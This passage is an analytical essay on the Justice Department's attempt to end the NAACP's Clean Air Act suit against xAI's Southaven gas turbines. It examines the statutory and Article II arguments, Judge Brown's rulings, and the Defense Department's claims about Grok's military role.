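The department argued that the bar "reinforces" federal control because it shows that Congress wanted government enforcement to come first. The bar would not be completely redundant under this theory, since it would still protect some cases, such as those brought by states. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program noted that the department largely did not explain how a rule about active prosecution could become a power to prevent enforcement altogether.

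The memorandum's explanation is mostly constitutional. The department said that if the government can stop a citizen suit only by prosecuting, it loses the freedom to decide that nobody should prosecute. However, the Act does not require EPA to sue xAI. EPA can take no action against the company, as it has done so far, but a private plaintiff may then continue its suit.

EPA could probably have used the diligent-prosecution bar without treating xAI harshly. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, exactly 60 days before it sued, according to The Dispute Index. EPA could have sued during those 60 days and agreed to lenient terms. In *Karr v. Hefner* (2007), an appeals court said that diligent prosecution need not be "far-reaching or zealous" or follow the private plaintiff's strategy. But EPA would have had to allege that xAI broke the law and ask for some remedy, and the Justice Department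 maintains that any penalty or shutdown order would be against the public interest.

### The False Claims Act comparison

Congress has expressly given the government a right to dismiss private suits under another law, the False Claims Act. That law allows private people to bring *qui tam* suits against anyone who defrauds the federal government. They sue in the government's name and keep a share of the money they recover.

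In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The government stayed out at first, but years later it asked the court to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court held that the government could seek dismissal if it had intervened, even years into the case. It also held that Rule 41 governs such requests and that judges should grant nearly all of them.

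The department relied on a footnote in *Polansky* stating that a judge has "no adjudicatory role" when Rule 41 entitles a party to dismissal. The footnote would help if Rule 41 entitled the government to dismiss the NAACP's claims, but that is the point in dispute. As Greenberg Traurig reported, the NAACP replied that *Polansky* involved a statute with materially different wording. The main differences are these:

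| | False Claims Act | Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| In whose name does the private party sue? | The government's | Its own |
| Who receives the money? | The government and the private party | The Treasury, with a limited exception |
| May the government intervene? | Yes | Yes, through EPA's administrator |
| May it dismiss over the private party's objection? | Yes, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing | The Act has no such provision |

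The last row is the most damaging for the department. Congress wrote the False Claims Act's dismissal provision in 1986, four years before it amended the citizen suit section of the Clean Air Act, but did not copy the provision into that section. The department's theory would also give the NAACP less protection than a *qui tam* plaintiff has, because the theory does not include a right to a hearing.

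The department's lawyers mentioned the express power to dismiss in a footnote explaining why the Fifth Circuit had found *qui tam* suits constitutional. Beveridge & Diamond observed that a victory for the department would create a similar implied power.

The government has a stronger argument on the penalties. A *qui tam* plaintiff has a personal stake in the recovery, whereas the NAACP would not keep any of the penalties it seeks from xAI, so the penalty claim looks more like the government's own. But this does not explain why the government should also be able to drop the request for an injunction, which would directly affect the air that the NAACP's members breathe. The department answered that a right to dismiss covers the entire action, so the court has no basis for separating the two requests.

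### Judge Brown's answer

On October 19, Judge Brown allowed the government to intervene but did not accept that this gave it control of the NAACP's case. Lin quoted her conclusion that EPA's role as a primary enforcer does not give the federal government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation". Brown's conclusion does not conflict with the *Dallas* decision, because in that case EPA had acted on the pollution.

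She also disagreed with the department about what counts as an agency's failure to enforce. She wrote that Congress intended to let people sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act. This covers both neglect and a deliberate policy of leaving a polluter alone.

The judge's reading of the diligent-prosecution bar was central to her ruling. She found that the bar was the only way Congress had specified for government enforcement to block a citizen suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). EPA had not used it.

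Judge Brown also considered an amendment to the Act that Congress rejected in 1990. It would have let EPA's administrator intervene in a citizen suit, take over the claims for civil penalties, and end the private plaintiff's penalty claims. This looks like strong evidence against the department, since the amendment would have been unnecessary if the government already had that power. The amendment was also narrower than the power the department now claims, because it covered only penalties.

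She gave it little weight, however. As Moltzen reported, she said it showed at most that some members of the 1990 Congress believed the Act did not let the administrator end a private plaintiff's claim. Her caution seems right. Legislators can vote against a proposal because they dislike it, because they think existing law already covers it, or because of something else in the bill. The NAACP does not need the amendment anyway, since the wording of the Act supports its position.

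Judge Brown called the government's national security rationale irrelevant to the motion. This was a mild rebuff, because the department itself had told her that its reasons did not determine the outcome. The question was whether the Act gave the government a right to dismiss, which did not depend on how good its reasons were. As a party, the government can still raise its concerns when the court considers a remedy. Judges ordinarily weigh the public interest before granting an injunction.

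Earthjustice quoted Judge Brown's finding that no "fairly possible" interpretation of the Act would let the government dismiss a citizen suit unilaterally. The phrase comes from the rule that a court can read a statute in a way that avoids a possible conflict with the Constitution, but only if the statute's words can reasonably support that reading. The department had asked for such a reading because of what it called serious constitutional doubts about citizen suits. Judge Brown said she did not share those doubts, and under her interpretation they could not have changed the Act's meaning.

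## Whether the Constitution gives the president control of citizen suits

The Justice Department's constitutional doubts about citizen suits come from Article II, which gives the executive power to the president. If only the executive branch may enforce federal law, Congress may have had no power to let the NAACP sue xAI against the government's wishes. Judge Brown did not share these doubts, but several Supreme Court justices and eight judges of the Fifth Circuit have expressed similar ones.

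The department and xAI drew different conclusions from this argument. In its June motion, the department asked Judge Brown to interpret the Clean Air Act as letting the executive dismiss any citizen suit, which would avoid a conflict with the Constitution without striking down the citizen suit provision. The law professor Steve Vladeck wrote in the newsletter One First that xAI had challenged the provision itself, arguing that it puts federal law enforcement outside the executive branch. If xAI is right, a suit like the NAACP's is invalid even when the government supports it.

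The department's more modest request relied on the canon of constitutional avoidance, the rule that courts prefer a reading of a statute that raises no serious constitutional doubts. The department therefore only had to show that citizen suits might violate Article II, and Judge Brown could have agreed without overturning an act of Congress. But she found on October 19 that the Act's wording did not allow the department's reading, so the canon did not apply. She therefore had to decide, on xAI's motion, whether Congress could let a private plaintiff continue a suit over the executive's objection.

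### Executive power and the choice not to enforce

Under Article II, the president holds the executive power and must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The U.S. Department of Justice first cited *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court said that the president holds all of this power. The department then argued that enforcing a law includes deciding when to leave a violation alone. It quoted a 2013 appeals court opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, on the president's power not to charge people who break federal law. It also cited a 2021 decision that treats civil enforcement much like criminal prosecution. Finally, it cited *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described the executive's authority over prosecutions as "conclusive and preclusive", meaning that neither Congress nor the courts may override it.

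These authorities mostly concern attempts to make the executive act, or to have a court review its decision not to act. The NAACP's suit does neither, so to win, the department also needs to show that when the executive decides not to enforce a law, nobody else may enforce it.

The Supreme Court came closest to saying this in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The department quoted the Court's statement that the executive branch chooses how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. But the Court was explaining why Congress may not authorize lawsuits by people who have suffered no harm. In the same part of the opinion, it imagined a factory that pollutes a Maine resident's land in violation of a federal environmental law. The Court said the Maine resident could sue but an unaffected person in Hawaii could not. The NAACP's members, who live near the Southaven plant and say they breathe its pollution,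 are much closer to the Maine resident's position. The example does not settle the matter, because the Court described damage to property and did not mention fines.

The department's account of the Act also includes an exception to presidential control, since state officials enforce the Act and do not answer to the president. The department replied that the federal government has used state officers, with the states' consent, since its earliest years, and that EPA supervises their work. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the president must hold all enforcement power, because it implies that outsiders may enforce federal law if history supports the practice and the executive keeps enough control.

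### Penalties payable to the Treasury

The department has a stronger argument about penalties. In *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court called seeking heavy penalties in court on behalf of the United States "a quintessentially executive power". The NAACP seeks the same penalties that EPA could, and the money would go to the same place. The Act lets a court direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit public health or the environment, but that is less than the maximum penalty for one day and would not compensate the plaintiffs either.

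The department argued that such a suit is public business, quoting *Ellis v. Gallatin Steel* (2004), in which the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals said that private plaintiffs under the Clean Air Act seek relief "on behalf of society as a whole".

Vladeck responds that the claim belongs to the plaintiffs. The NAACP sued in its own name over pollution in its members' lungs, unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, who sues over an injury to the government. Vladeck is right about the harm, but the department is also right that the fine is public. The two sides disagree about which of these facts determines whether the NAACP is using its own power or the government's, and the Supreme Court has so far avoided deciding.

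### What *Laidlaw* decided

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000) is the Supreme Court's leading decision on private plaintiffs who seek public fines. Environmental groups had sued the owner of a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina for discharging too much mercury into a river. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800 but no injunction, because the company had largely come into compliance by then. One question for the Supreme Court was whether the groups had standing to seek penalties that would go to the government and not to them.

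The Court held, seven to two, that people who used the river could sue for fines even though the Treasury keeps the money. It reasoned that fines protect them by discouraging the polluter from repeating the violation. The ruling concerned Article III, which limits the kinds of disputes that federal courts may hear, and Article II was not before the Court.

Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but wrote in a solo concurrence that private suits for public fines raised "difficult and fundamental questions" about the president's responsibilities. He wanted to leave those questions for a case in which the parties had argued them. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. Scalia called the plaintiff in such a suit a "self-appointed mini-EPA". He found it "constitutionally bizarre" that officials could avoid private enforcement only by suing the polluter themselves,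 which deprived them of the choice not to sue.

The department relied heavily on both opinions, but they give it less support than its quotations suggest. Kennedy raised the Article II question without answering it, and Scalia, despite his forceful language, said his dissent was not deciding it. No justice in *Laidlaw* concluded that citizen suits violate Article II.

*Laidlaw* does not settle the question for the NAACP either. The majority thought Scalia's fears were exaggerated partly because the Justice Department had supported that suit from the beginning, whereas the department is trying to end the Southaven suit. The department accepted that *Laidlaw* binds Judge Brown on standing, but asked her not to extend the Court's reasoning about deterrence to Article II.

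### *Riley* and the history of private enforcement

The Fifth Circuit ruled directly on Article II in *Riley v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital* (2001), though under a different statute, the False Claims Act. The full court upheld the act's *qui tam* suits and said that Article II does not make litigation by the executive "the exclusive means of enforcing federal law". *Riley* binds Judge Brown, and that statement is probably the most useful one for the NAACP in the circuit's precedents.

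The court's reasons apply better to fraud suits than to pollution suits. It gave weight to the Founding generation's acceptance of private suits like these fraud suits, and to the "significant amount of control" that the executive keeps over them, including an express power to dismiss. The department says that Clean Air Act suits have no comparable history and that, unless the Act is read as the department proposes, the executive has no comparable control over them.

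The department is largely right about control. Under Judge Brown's interpretation, the government has several ways to influence a citizen suit but cannot simply stop one.

The historical argument is less convincing. The department says no evidence from the Founding era shows private citizens seeking fines that went only to the Treasury. In July, the NAACP replied by pointing to common-law antecedents (MLex, *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution*, 2026). *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* (Phillis, 2026) reports that many experts see American history as full of private people enforcing the law, though the challengers deny this. Early Congresses did pass statutes that let informers sue lawbreakers and keep part of the penalty.

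The department distinguishes those informers because they kept a share. If that difference matters, Congress could bring citizen suits closer to the historical model by paying the NAACP half of any fine, and a plaintiff suing for profit would have a better constitutional case than a neighbor who receives nothing. That is a strange result for an argument about presidential control, because paying the plaintiff gives the president no more say over the suit. The department could answer that judges accept the old practice only because it is old and should not extend it. Its objection to the NAACP's suit would then be mainly that Congress invented this kind of lawsuit in 1970.

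Even the older practice may be at risk. Beveridge & Diamond pointed out that in the 2023 *Polansky* case, three justices raised questions about private control of the government's litigation. Justice Thomas did so in dissent, and Justice Kavanaugh in a separate opinion that Justice Barrett joined. All three are still on the Court, and they may not find *Riley* very persuasive.

### The divided judges in *ExxonMobil*

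Fifth Circuit judges disagreed about citizen suits more recently in *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil* (2024). Two environmental groups had sued over Exxon's refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas, which by Vladeck's account had more than 16,000 days of Clean Air Act violations over eight years. Exxon had reported the violations itself, and Texas regulators had responded with small penalties. The groups won a $14.25 million penalty, a record for a citizen suit. The full Fifth Circuit left it in place, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's final appeal.

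In the dissent that the department also used to interpret the Act, Judge Jones and seven colleagues warned that citizen suits could "usurp" the executive's main responsibility for prosecution. Judge Eugene Davis, joined by six others, saw no Article II problem in that case because the Act's limits keep private plaintiffs from overstepping their role, the United States supported the suit, and Congress wanted citizens to enforce the Act.

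In total, eight judges had doubts and seven did not. Neither opinion is binding, because Jones wrote in dissent and Davis lacked a majority. But the count suggests that the government and xAI could find sympathetic judges on appeal.

The department pointed out that one of Davis's reasons, the government's support, is missing in the Southaven case. The other two still apply. It is also unclear how much the government's support could affect whether a statute is constitutional. If it were essential, the same suit could be lawful under one administration and unlawful under the next, without any change in the Act or the Constitution. The department could answer that executive discretion is supposed to work this way, because voters can replace a president whose priorities they dislike. Davis's opinion does not resolve this.

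### Civil rights and antitrust suits

The NAACP responded to the June motion by emphasizing that Congress had written the right to sue into federal law. The department acknowledged that private people who have suffered an injury may sue under many federal statutes, and that such suits are usually constitutional even when Congress wanted them to supplement government enforcement. It gave the examples of employment discrimination cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and private antitrust cases under the Clayton Act.

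The department says that these suits differ because they give the plaintiff a personal remedy. A worker can win back a job and lost pay, and a business can recover its losses from an illegal cartel. A Clean Air Act plaintiff can't collect damages. Leaving aside legal costs, the main remedies compare as follows:

| Law | What a private plaintiff can obtain | Who receives any payment |
|---|---|---|
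| Clean Air Act | Injunction and civil penalties | The Treasury, with a limited exception |
| Clean Water Act | Injunction and civil penalties | The Treasury |
| Endangered Species Act | Injunction | No payment |
| Civil Rights Act, Title II (restaurants, hotels and similar businesses) | Injunction | No payment |
| Civil Rights Act, Title VII (employment) | Injunction, reinstatement, back pay and, in some cases, damages | The plaintiff |
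| Clayton Act (antitrust) | Injunction and three times the plaintiff's losses | The plaintiff |

The distinction works fairly well for penalties. It fits antitrust law a little less neatly, because two-thirds of the award is on top of the plaintiff's losses and is meant largely to punish and deter. But that money still goes to the person who was harmed.

Title II of the Civil Rights Act is a harder example for the department. Private plaintiffs suing under it can obtain only an order to stop discriminating, which also benefits every other customer. In *Newman v. Piggie Park* (1968), which involved a South Carolina barbecue chain that refused to serve Black customers, the Supreme Court said that such a plaintiff acts as a "private attorney general" carrying out a policy of the highest importance to Congress. The department uses the same phrase to argue that the NAACP is doing the government's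 work. If suing on everyone's behalf were a constitutional defect, suits against segregated restaurants would have the same defect.

Vladeck warned that the department's theory could threaten Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and whistleblower protections. This overstates the position in the motion, where the department expressly distinguished such cases. Sean Radomski, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning organization challenging citizen suits in another case, made a similar distinction. He told the Associated Press that the foundation objects to private suits whose fines go to the Treasury, and that civil rights cases with damages for the victims would be unaffected.

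But Vladeck's warning does apply to the department's broader claim about executive discretion. The exemption for civil rights suits depends on who receives the money, which is irrelevant to the argument from discretion. If the executive's choice not to enforce the Clean Air Act prevents a neighbor from suing, the same choice under an employment law could prevent a worker from suing. The department's only explanation for why its discretion would be final in one case and not the other relies on the penalties.

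### Whether the argument covers injunctions

The department's objection depends largely on the penalties, which go to the government, so it is weakest against the NAACP's request to shut down the turbines. An order to stop polluting gives the plaintiffs' members cleaner air and sends no money to the government. It resembles the orders courts have long issued against private nuisances such as smoke.

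The department's memorandum makes little constitutional argument about injunctions. It relies on the claim that a right to dismiss covers the whole case, which requires a court to accept the department's reading of the Act. Judge Brown did not accept that reading, so an appeals court that agreed with her but had constitutional doubts about penalties would need another way to resolve them.

The obvious remedy would be to remove the penalties and leave the rest of the statute. Courts often strike down only the invalid part of a statute, and the Clean Air Act has a clause that preserves its other provisions if one is invalid. The NAACP would then lose a claim that could be worth tens of millions of dollars to the Treasury, but could still ask for an order stopping the turbines.

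To bar injunctions as well, a court would have to adopt the broader theory that private plaintiffs need the executive's permission to enforce public laws. That theory would again raise the difficulty with Title II of the Civil Rights Act.

### xAI's private nondelegation claim

xAI also relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government's ability to give its powers to private parties. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, explains that private parties may help carry out government functions only under an agency with authority and oversight over their activities. Giving them unsupervised power may also violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, particularly when companies can regulate their competitors.

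The doctrine goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided whether to approve them.

On June 11, 2026, four days before the Justice Department filed its motion for xAI, the Fifth Circuit used the doctrine to hold that Congress could not give a private corporation the power to enforce rules for horse racing (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*, 2026). The court let the corporation keep its power to write rules because Congress had changed the law so that the Federal Trade Commission no longer had to accept the corporation's policy choices (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

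This helps xAI up to a point. The judges cared whether a federal agency could overrule the private body, and under Judge Brown's interpretation EPA cannot overrule the NAACP. But the racing corporation was acting as a regulator. The statute let it investigate people in the industry, issue subpoenas, impose sanctions and sue. Of these powers, the NAACP has only the power to sue. It cannot fine xAI or order a turbine to stop, and if it wins, a federal judge will decide what the company must do. A lawsuit by a private party who claims to have suffered harm is also much more ordinary than a private company policing an industry.

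### The October 30 ruling

Judge Brown rejected both of xAI's constitutional claims on October 30. She held that Congress could let private parties sue under the Act without violating Article II or the nondelegation doctrine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit* (2026). Her main reason was that plaintiffs in citizen suits sue for themselves, in their own names, and for penalties that redress their own harm, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

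That finding answers both claims. If the NAACP is using its own right to sue, it takes nothing from the president, and Congress has not given it any governmental authority that an agency would need to supervise. Judge Brown therefore did not have to show that EPA controls citizen suits as closely as the government controls fraud suits.

Her description of the plaintiffs is easy to accept for the injunction but harder to accept for the penalties. She needed the idea from *Laidlaw* that fines protect people by deterring pollution to say that a fine paid to the Treasury redresses harm to the NAACP's members. The department had asked her not to extend that idea to Article II, but she did. The extension seems natural, because a remedy that protects the plaintiff is some evidence that the plaintiff is suing for personal reasons. But a person can have a private reason for using a public power, and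 Kennedy evidently did not think that the standing decision had settled the Article II question.

Her conclusion agrees with earlier decisions. Vladeck wrote in June that district courts had uniformly upheld citizen suit provisions against Article II challenges, and in July the NAACP said that no court had ruled the other way. But district court decisions do not bind the Fifth Circuit, where eight judges have expressed doubts, and the Supreme Court could reconsider *Laidlaw*.

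### Water, waste and species laws

A ruling for xAI or the government would affect much more than air pollution. Beveridge & Diamond said the same logic could apply to the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act, and the main federal laws on hazardous waste and contaminated sites. The wording of these statutes differs in some respects, so the department's argument about a right to dismiss might succeed under only some of them. A constitutional ruling would depend less on those differences.

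The effect of a ruling against citizen suits on each law would depend on the court's reasoning. The Clean Water Act lets private plaintiffs seek penalties for the Treasury, while the Endangered Species Act lets them seek only injunctions. A ruling against private suits for penalties would directly affect the Clean Water Act, but it could leave intact a suit to protect an owl's habitat under the Endangered Species Act. Both laws would be affected if the court held that all public enforcement needs the president's consent.

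Vladeck credited a citizen suit with forcing the cleanup of Boston Harbor in the 1980s, when Massachusetts was letting raw sewage flow into it and regulators did nothing. Phillis credited another with ensuring the removal of lead pipes in Flint, Michigan. In both cases the main benefit was that a government body changed its behavior, which a fine alone might not have achieved. State and local governments also bring citizen suits, so a president with a veto could end a city's suit as well as an advocacy group's.

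According to Phillis, a federal guidance memo now allows enforcement that could slow energy projects only in extreme cases, such as an "imminent and substantial threat to human health". Citizen suits matter more when the government enforces less, which is also when executive control over them would have the most effect. A defender of the department's position could argue that voters chose an administration with different priorities and that unelected groups should not be able to frustrate them. But Congress was also elected, and it wrote a provision that lets people sue when officials decline to.

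Vladeck suggested that Congress amend the Act to state that the government's right to intervene does not include a right to end the case. This would address the department's interpretation of the statute but not xAI's Article II claim, since Congress cannot change the Constitution with an ordinary law.

Supreme Court decisions since *Laidlaw* have made that claim more plausible. Reinoehl's *Trump's DOJ Attempts to Erode Another Pillar of Citizens' Involvement*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, connected the department's motion with *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Court struck down limits on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. *Slaughter* concerned government officials, not private plaintiffs, so it supports the claim only indirectly. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told the Associated Press that the challenges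 would once have had almost no chance, but that a victory is now "not implausible".

### *Tennessee Riverkeeper v. City of Springfield*

xAI's case is one of four in which challengers were attacking citizen suits in federal court as of August 2026. Another is a Clean Water Act case from Springfield, Tennessee, a town of about 19,000 people north of Nashville. The environmental group Tennessee Riverkeeper accuses the town of letting too much sewage flow from its treatment plant into a nearby creek. Phillis described the suit as routine until the Pacific Legal Foundation agreed to represent the town and turned its defense into a constitutional challenge. Beveridge & Diamond cite a filing in the case dated June 15, the day on which the Justice Department moved to end the NAACP's suit.

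The foundation says this was Tennessee Riverkeeper's thirty-first Clean Water Act suit since 2010, and presents the number as evidence that an unelected group has taken over a public prosecutor's work and is making others spend money defending themselves. Radomski argued that the government should hold this power because it "remains accountable to the people". The number could equally mean that many sewage plants in the region were exceeding their limits, and the foundation's complaint about accountability would be the same if the group had filed only one suit.

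The Springfield case may be a better test of the constitutional argument than the Southaven case. It does not involve artificial intelligence, military contracts or a defendant with ties to the president, so a court could more easily consider Article II alone. It is also in the Sixth Circuit, where *Ellis* is a precedent. The judges in *Ellis* were not deciding an Article II question, but they said that citizen plaintiffs act for society as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with Judge Brown's view that such plaintiffs sue for themselves.

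If the Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the question. Phillis reported that the challengers' immediate difficulty is winning an early case and creating that disagreement. Richard Lazarus, an environmental law professor at Harvard, said that specialists had been waiting for this kind of challenge since *Laidlaw*, and that the Court is now "more like Scalia's court" than it was when Scalia was alive.

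## The national security and state economy claims

The Article II argument would apply to a citizen suit against any polluter. The Justice Department wants to end this one in particular because the military uses Grok, and Mississippi wants to end it because a shutdown would hurt the state's economy. The department attached two statements to its June motion, a declaration on the military's use of Grok by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, and a letter on the state's economy from Governor Tate Reeves.

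### The Stanley declaration

In a sworn declaration of about four pages, Stanley describes Grok as one of only four proprietary models that can support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on the military's Secret and Top Secret networks. The military uses a version called the Grok Gov Model, which Stanley says has features "found in no other frontier AI model". The Justice Department quoted these passages in its memorandum but did not name the features or the other models.

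The passage that drew the most attention concerns Operation Epic Fury, the Trump administration's name for the war against Iran that began in late February 2026. Stanley credited Grok with helping US forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, which C4ISRNET (2026) reported were the first four days of combat. Grok did this work inside the Maven Smart System, software that the military uses for targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment.

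On the lawsuit, Stanley said that if a lack of energy or spare computing power kept the military from deploying, refining and upgrading the Grok Gov Model, many of the tools its personnel use would be "severely impacted".

### From the turbines to the battlefield

The national security claim counts against the NAACP's request only if stopping the turbines would leave Colossus 2 short of power, the shortage would hold Grok back, the military's version of Grok would suffer as a result, and the military has no good substitute. The Justice Department's evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

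#### The turbines and Colossus 2

Nobody disputes that the turbines power xAI's computers. Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), sent on the NAACP's behalf, names Colossus 2 as the data center they power, while C4ISRNET names both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The department wrote that the turbines "help power Grok", which does not specify how much electricity comes from other sources.

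The size of the loss would also depend on when the temporary turbines stopped running. They are due to retire by July 2027, so the military will have to do without them anyway, but a court order could stop them before the permanent plant is ready.

#### Colossus 2 and Grok

Beecher Local's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center* (2026) describes Colossus 2 as the main training facility for Grok-4. Musk also called the Colossus sites "training compute" in a January announcement from the Office of Governor Tate Reeves (2026). Training is the long computation that produces a model. The finished model is essentially a very large file that can run on other suitable computers, so a power cut at a training site would delay the next version of Grok before it stopped the current one.

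That is mostly the harm Stanley described. According to C4ISRNET, the declaration warns that xAI would lose capacity to train and develop future versions. In October, xAI made a much stronger claim, telling an appeals court that "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). That would be true only if xAI used the power from Southaven to run Grok as well as train it, and couldn't move the work elsewhere. This is possible, but Stanley's narrower claim is easier to believe.

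The warning about spare computing power is harder to reconcile with a recent deal by SpaceX, xAI's parent. In May, *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (Krietzberg, 2026) reported that SpaceX had leased the entire capacity of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a rival AI company. About five weeks later, Stanley told the court that "limited reserve compute capability" could harm the military. The department could answer that Grok needs Colossus 2 even more because Colossus 1 is leased out, but in that case SpaceX's commercial decision partly caused the shortage.

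xAI's October brief complicates this further. Bot Mutiny quoted its claim that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If so, some of the power at stake isn't serving Grok at all. On the other hand, a shutdown might then also affect models that the military could use in Grok's place.

#### Grok and the military's version

Stanley wrote, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial models. Better commercial models should therefore lead to better military ones, and slower training at Colossus 2 could eventually slow improvements to the Grok Gov Model.

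The department never claims in its memorandum that the Grok Gov Model also runs at Colossus 2. It probably doesn't, at least for classified work, because the military keeps its classified networks apart from the public internet, and models on those networks normally run on computers approved for the purpose. If that is the case here, the existing model would keep working if the turbines stopped, but the military would get its upgrades later. Such a delay can matter during a war, but it is a slower and less certain harm than the department suggests on its opening page, where it describes the NAACP as trying to "shut off the power supply" for innovation that supports military operations.

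Some coverage, including the summary that introduces *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026), says the Defense Department called the data center itself critical to national security, but the passages the Justice Department quoted are about Grok.

#### The military's version and the strikes on Iran

Grok's role in the strikes on the 2,000 targets is unclear. According to Spill, Stanley credited "MSS workflows", meaning work done through Maven as a whole, with enabling the strikes. The Justice Department's memorandum made Grok the subject of the sentence and put Maven in parentheses. Stanley did call the result a testament to the efficiency that the Grok Gov Model made possible, but did not explain what Grok contributed to Maven, which is a large system. Grok could have done anything from proposing targets to summarizing reports.

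The timing also leaves Grok's role in the targeting work unclear. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported on February 23, 2026, that xAI had signed an agreement to allow Grok's use in classified systems, where Claude had until then been the only model available. The war began before the end of that month. If the 96 hours were the first four days of combat, the military had at most a few days to start using Grok for targeting. That could have happened if engineers had prepared the connection in advance, but Claude was already in place, and Stanley's declaration gives no dates for Grok's use.

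Stanley also wrote that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day on the top-secret network, or roughly 1.5 billion words. As C4ISRNET reports it, the figure covers Maven's users in general, so it does not show Grok's share.

Stanley counts two other models as suitable for classified networks. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) reports that the military also offers Grok for unclassified work on a website called GenAI.mil, alongside Gemini and ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that service members may use both ChatGPT and Grok there for sensitive but unclassified information. Losing one of three models on the classified networks would be more serious than losing one of three on the website, especially if Grok really has unique features. The Pentagon had also been threatening Anthropic in a dispute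 over Claude's safeguards, and Axios wrote in February that it might soon need a replacement for Claude. A shortage of alternatives is therefore plausible, though the Pentagon's own dispute with Anthropic would be part of the cause.

### The executive orders

The department cited three presidential documents to show that the lawsuit conflicts with federal policy. In Executive Order 14156, signed on his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency and called expanding energy infrastructure "an immediate and pressing priority". Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In NSPM-11, a national security memorandum dated June 5, 2026, ten days before the motion, Trump accused earlier administrations of slowing the military's adoption of AI and creating "dangerous dependencies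 on single vendors".

The department also cited an EPA initiative that makes supporting AI a priority, and a December 2025 memorandum in which EPA's enforcement office told staff that their work "must properly consider Executive Orders".

An executive order cannot change what the Clean Air Act requires, and the department did not argue that these orders excuse xAI from needing a permit. It used them as evidence of what the administration wants, and they are good evidence of that. But the two policies from January 2025 are so broad that almost any new power plant or data center would fit them, so the same reasoning could justify ending many other citizen suits.

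The line about single vendors can support either side. Keeping Grok available gives the military one more supplier to choose from. But if the military could not manage without Grok, it would have the kind of dependency Trump criticized.

### Governor Reeves's letter

Reeves wrote the letter on May 29, about two weeks after the department told the court that it might step in. The letter was probably meant for federal officials, because Reeves urged the recipient to "take immediate action to intervene", and a court cannot intervene in its own case. Mississippi Today, however, described it as a letter to the court.

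Reeves warned that a shutdown would "create an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". In January, the governor's office announced that xAI would invest $20 billion in Mississippi, and Musk said that the company was building its third data center in the Memphis area. Newsday reported that Reeves predicted the investment would bring hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of indirect ones. Even with close to a thousand permanent jobs, the investment would exceed $20 million per job, so the main economic effects are likely to come from construction and taxes.

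The letter is less persuasive about how the lawsuit would cause the disruption. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee. The permanent plant in Southaven has its own permit, which an order against the temporary turbines would not cancel. Mississippi itself has since ordered the temporary turbines retired. The state can still reasonably say that a sudden stop would be more disruptive than a gradual one, and "immediate" may be the most important word in Reeves's sentence. But the letter better supports a careful schedule for shutting down the turbines than ending the suit.

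Reeves also warned in the letter that the suit would upset the Act's "delicate balance of cooperative Federalism", the arrangement in which Washington sets air standards and the states carry them out. Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines* that Mississippi has argued the suit threatens its ability to regulate its own environment. The state's regulators wrote the permit rule, so it is natural for them to object when a private group tells a federal judge that they have misread it. However, Congress authorized citizen suits in the same Act that gives the states their role.

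### Why the department did not try to prove its reasons

The Justice Department's legal argument did not depend on its reasons for the motion, because the department maintained that courts may not review them. Much of the news coverage nevertheless treated national security as central to the motion. The Mississippi Free Press (2026), for example, opened its report with the department's argument that the turbines are vital to national security.

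That argument therefore did not depend on whether Stanley's declaration was accurate. The motion gave Judge Brown no reason to test Stanley's claims, and the department had little need to explain the missing steps connecting the turbines to the military's work.

The claimed power also extends beyond national security, so a future administration could end a citizen suit because it wanted cheaper electricity or disliked the plaintiff.

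### Replies from the critics

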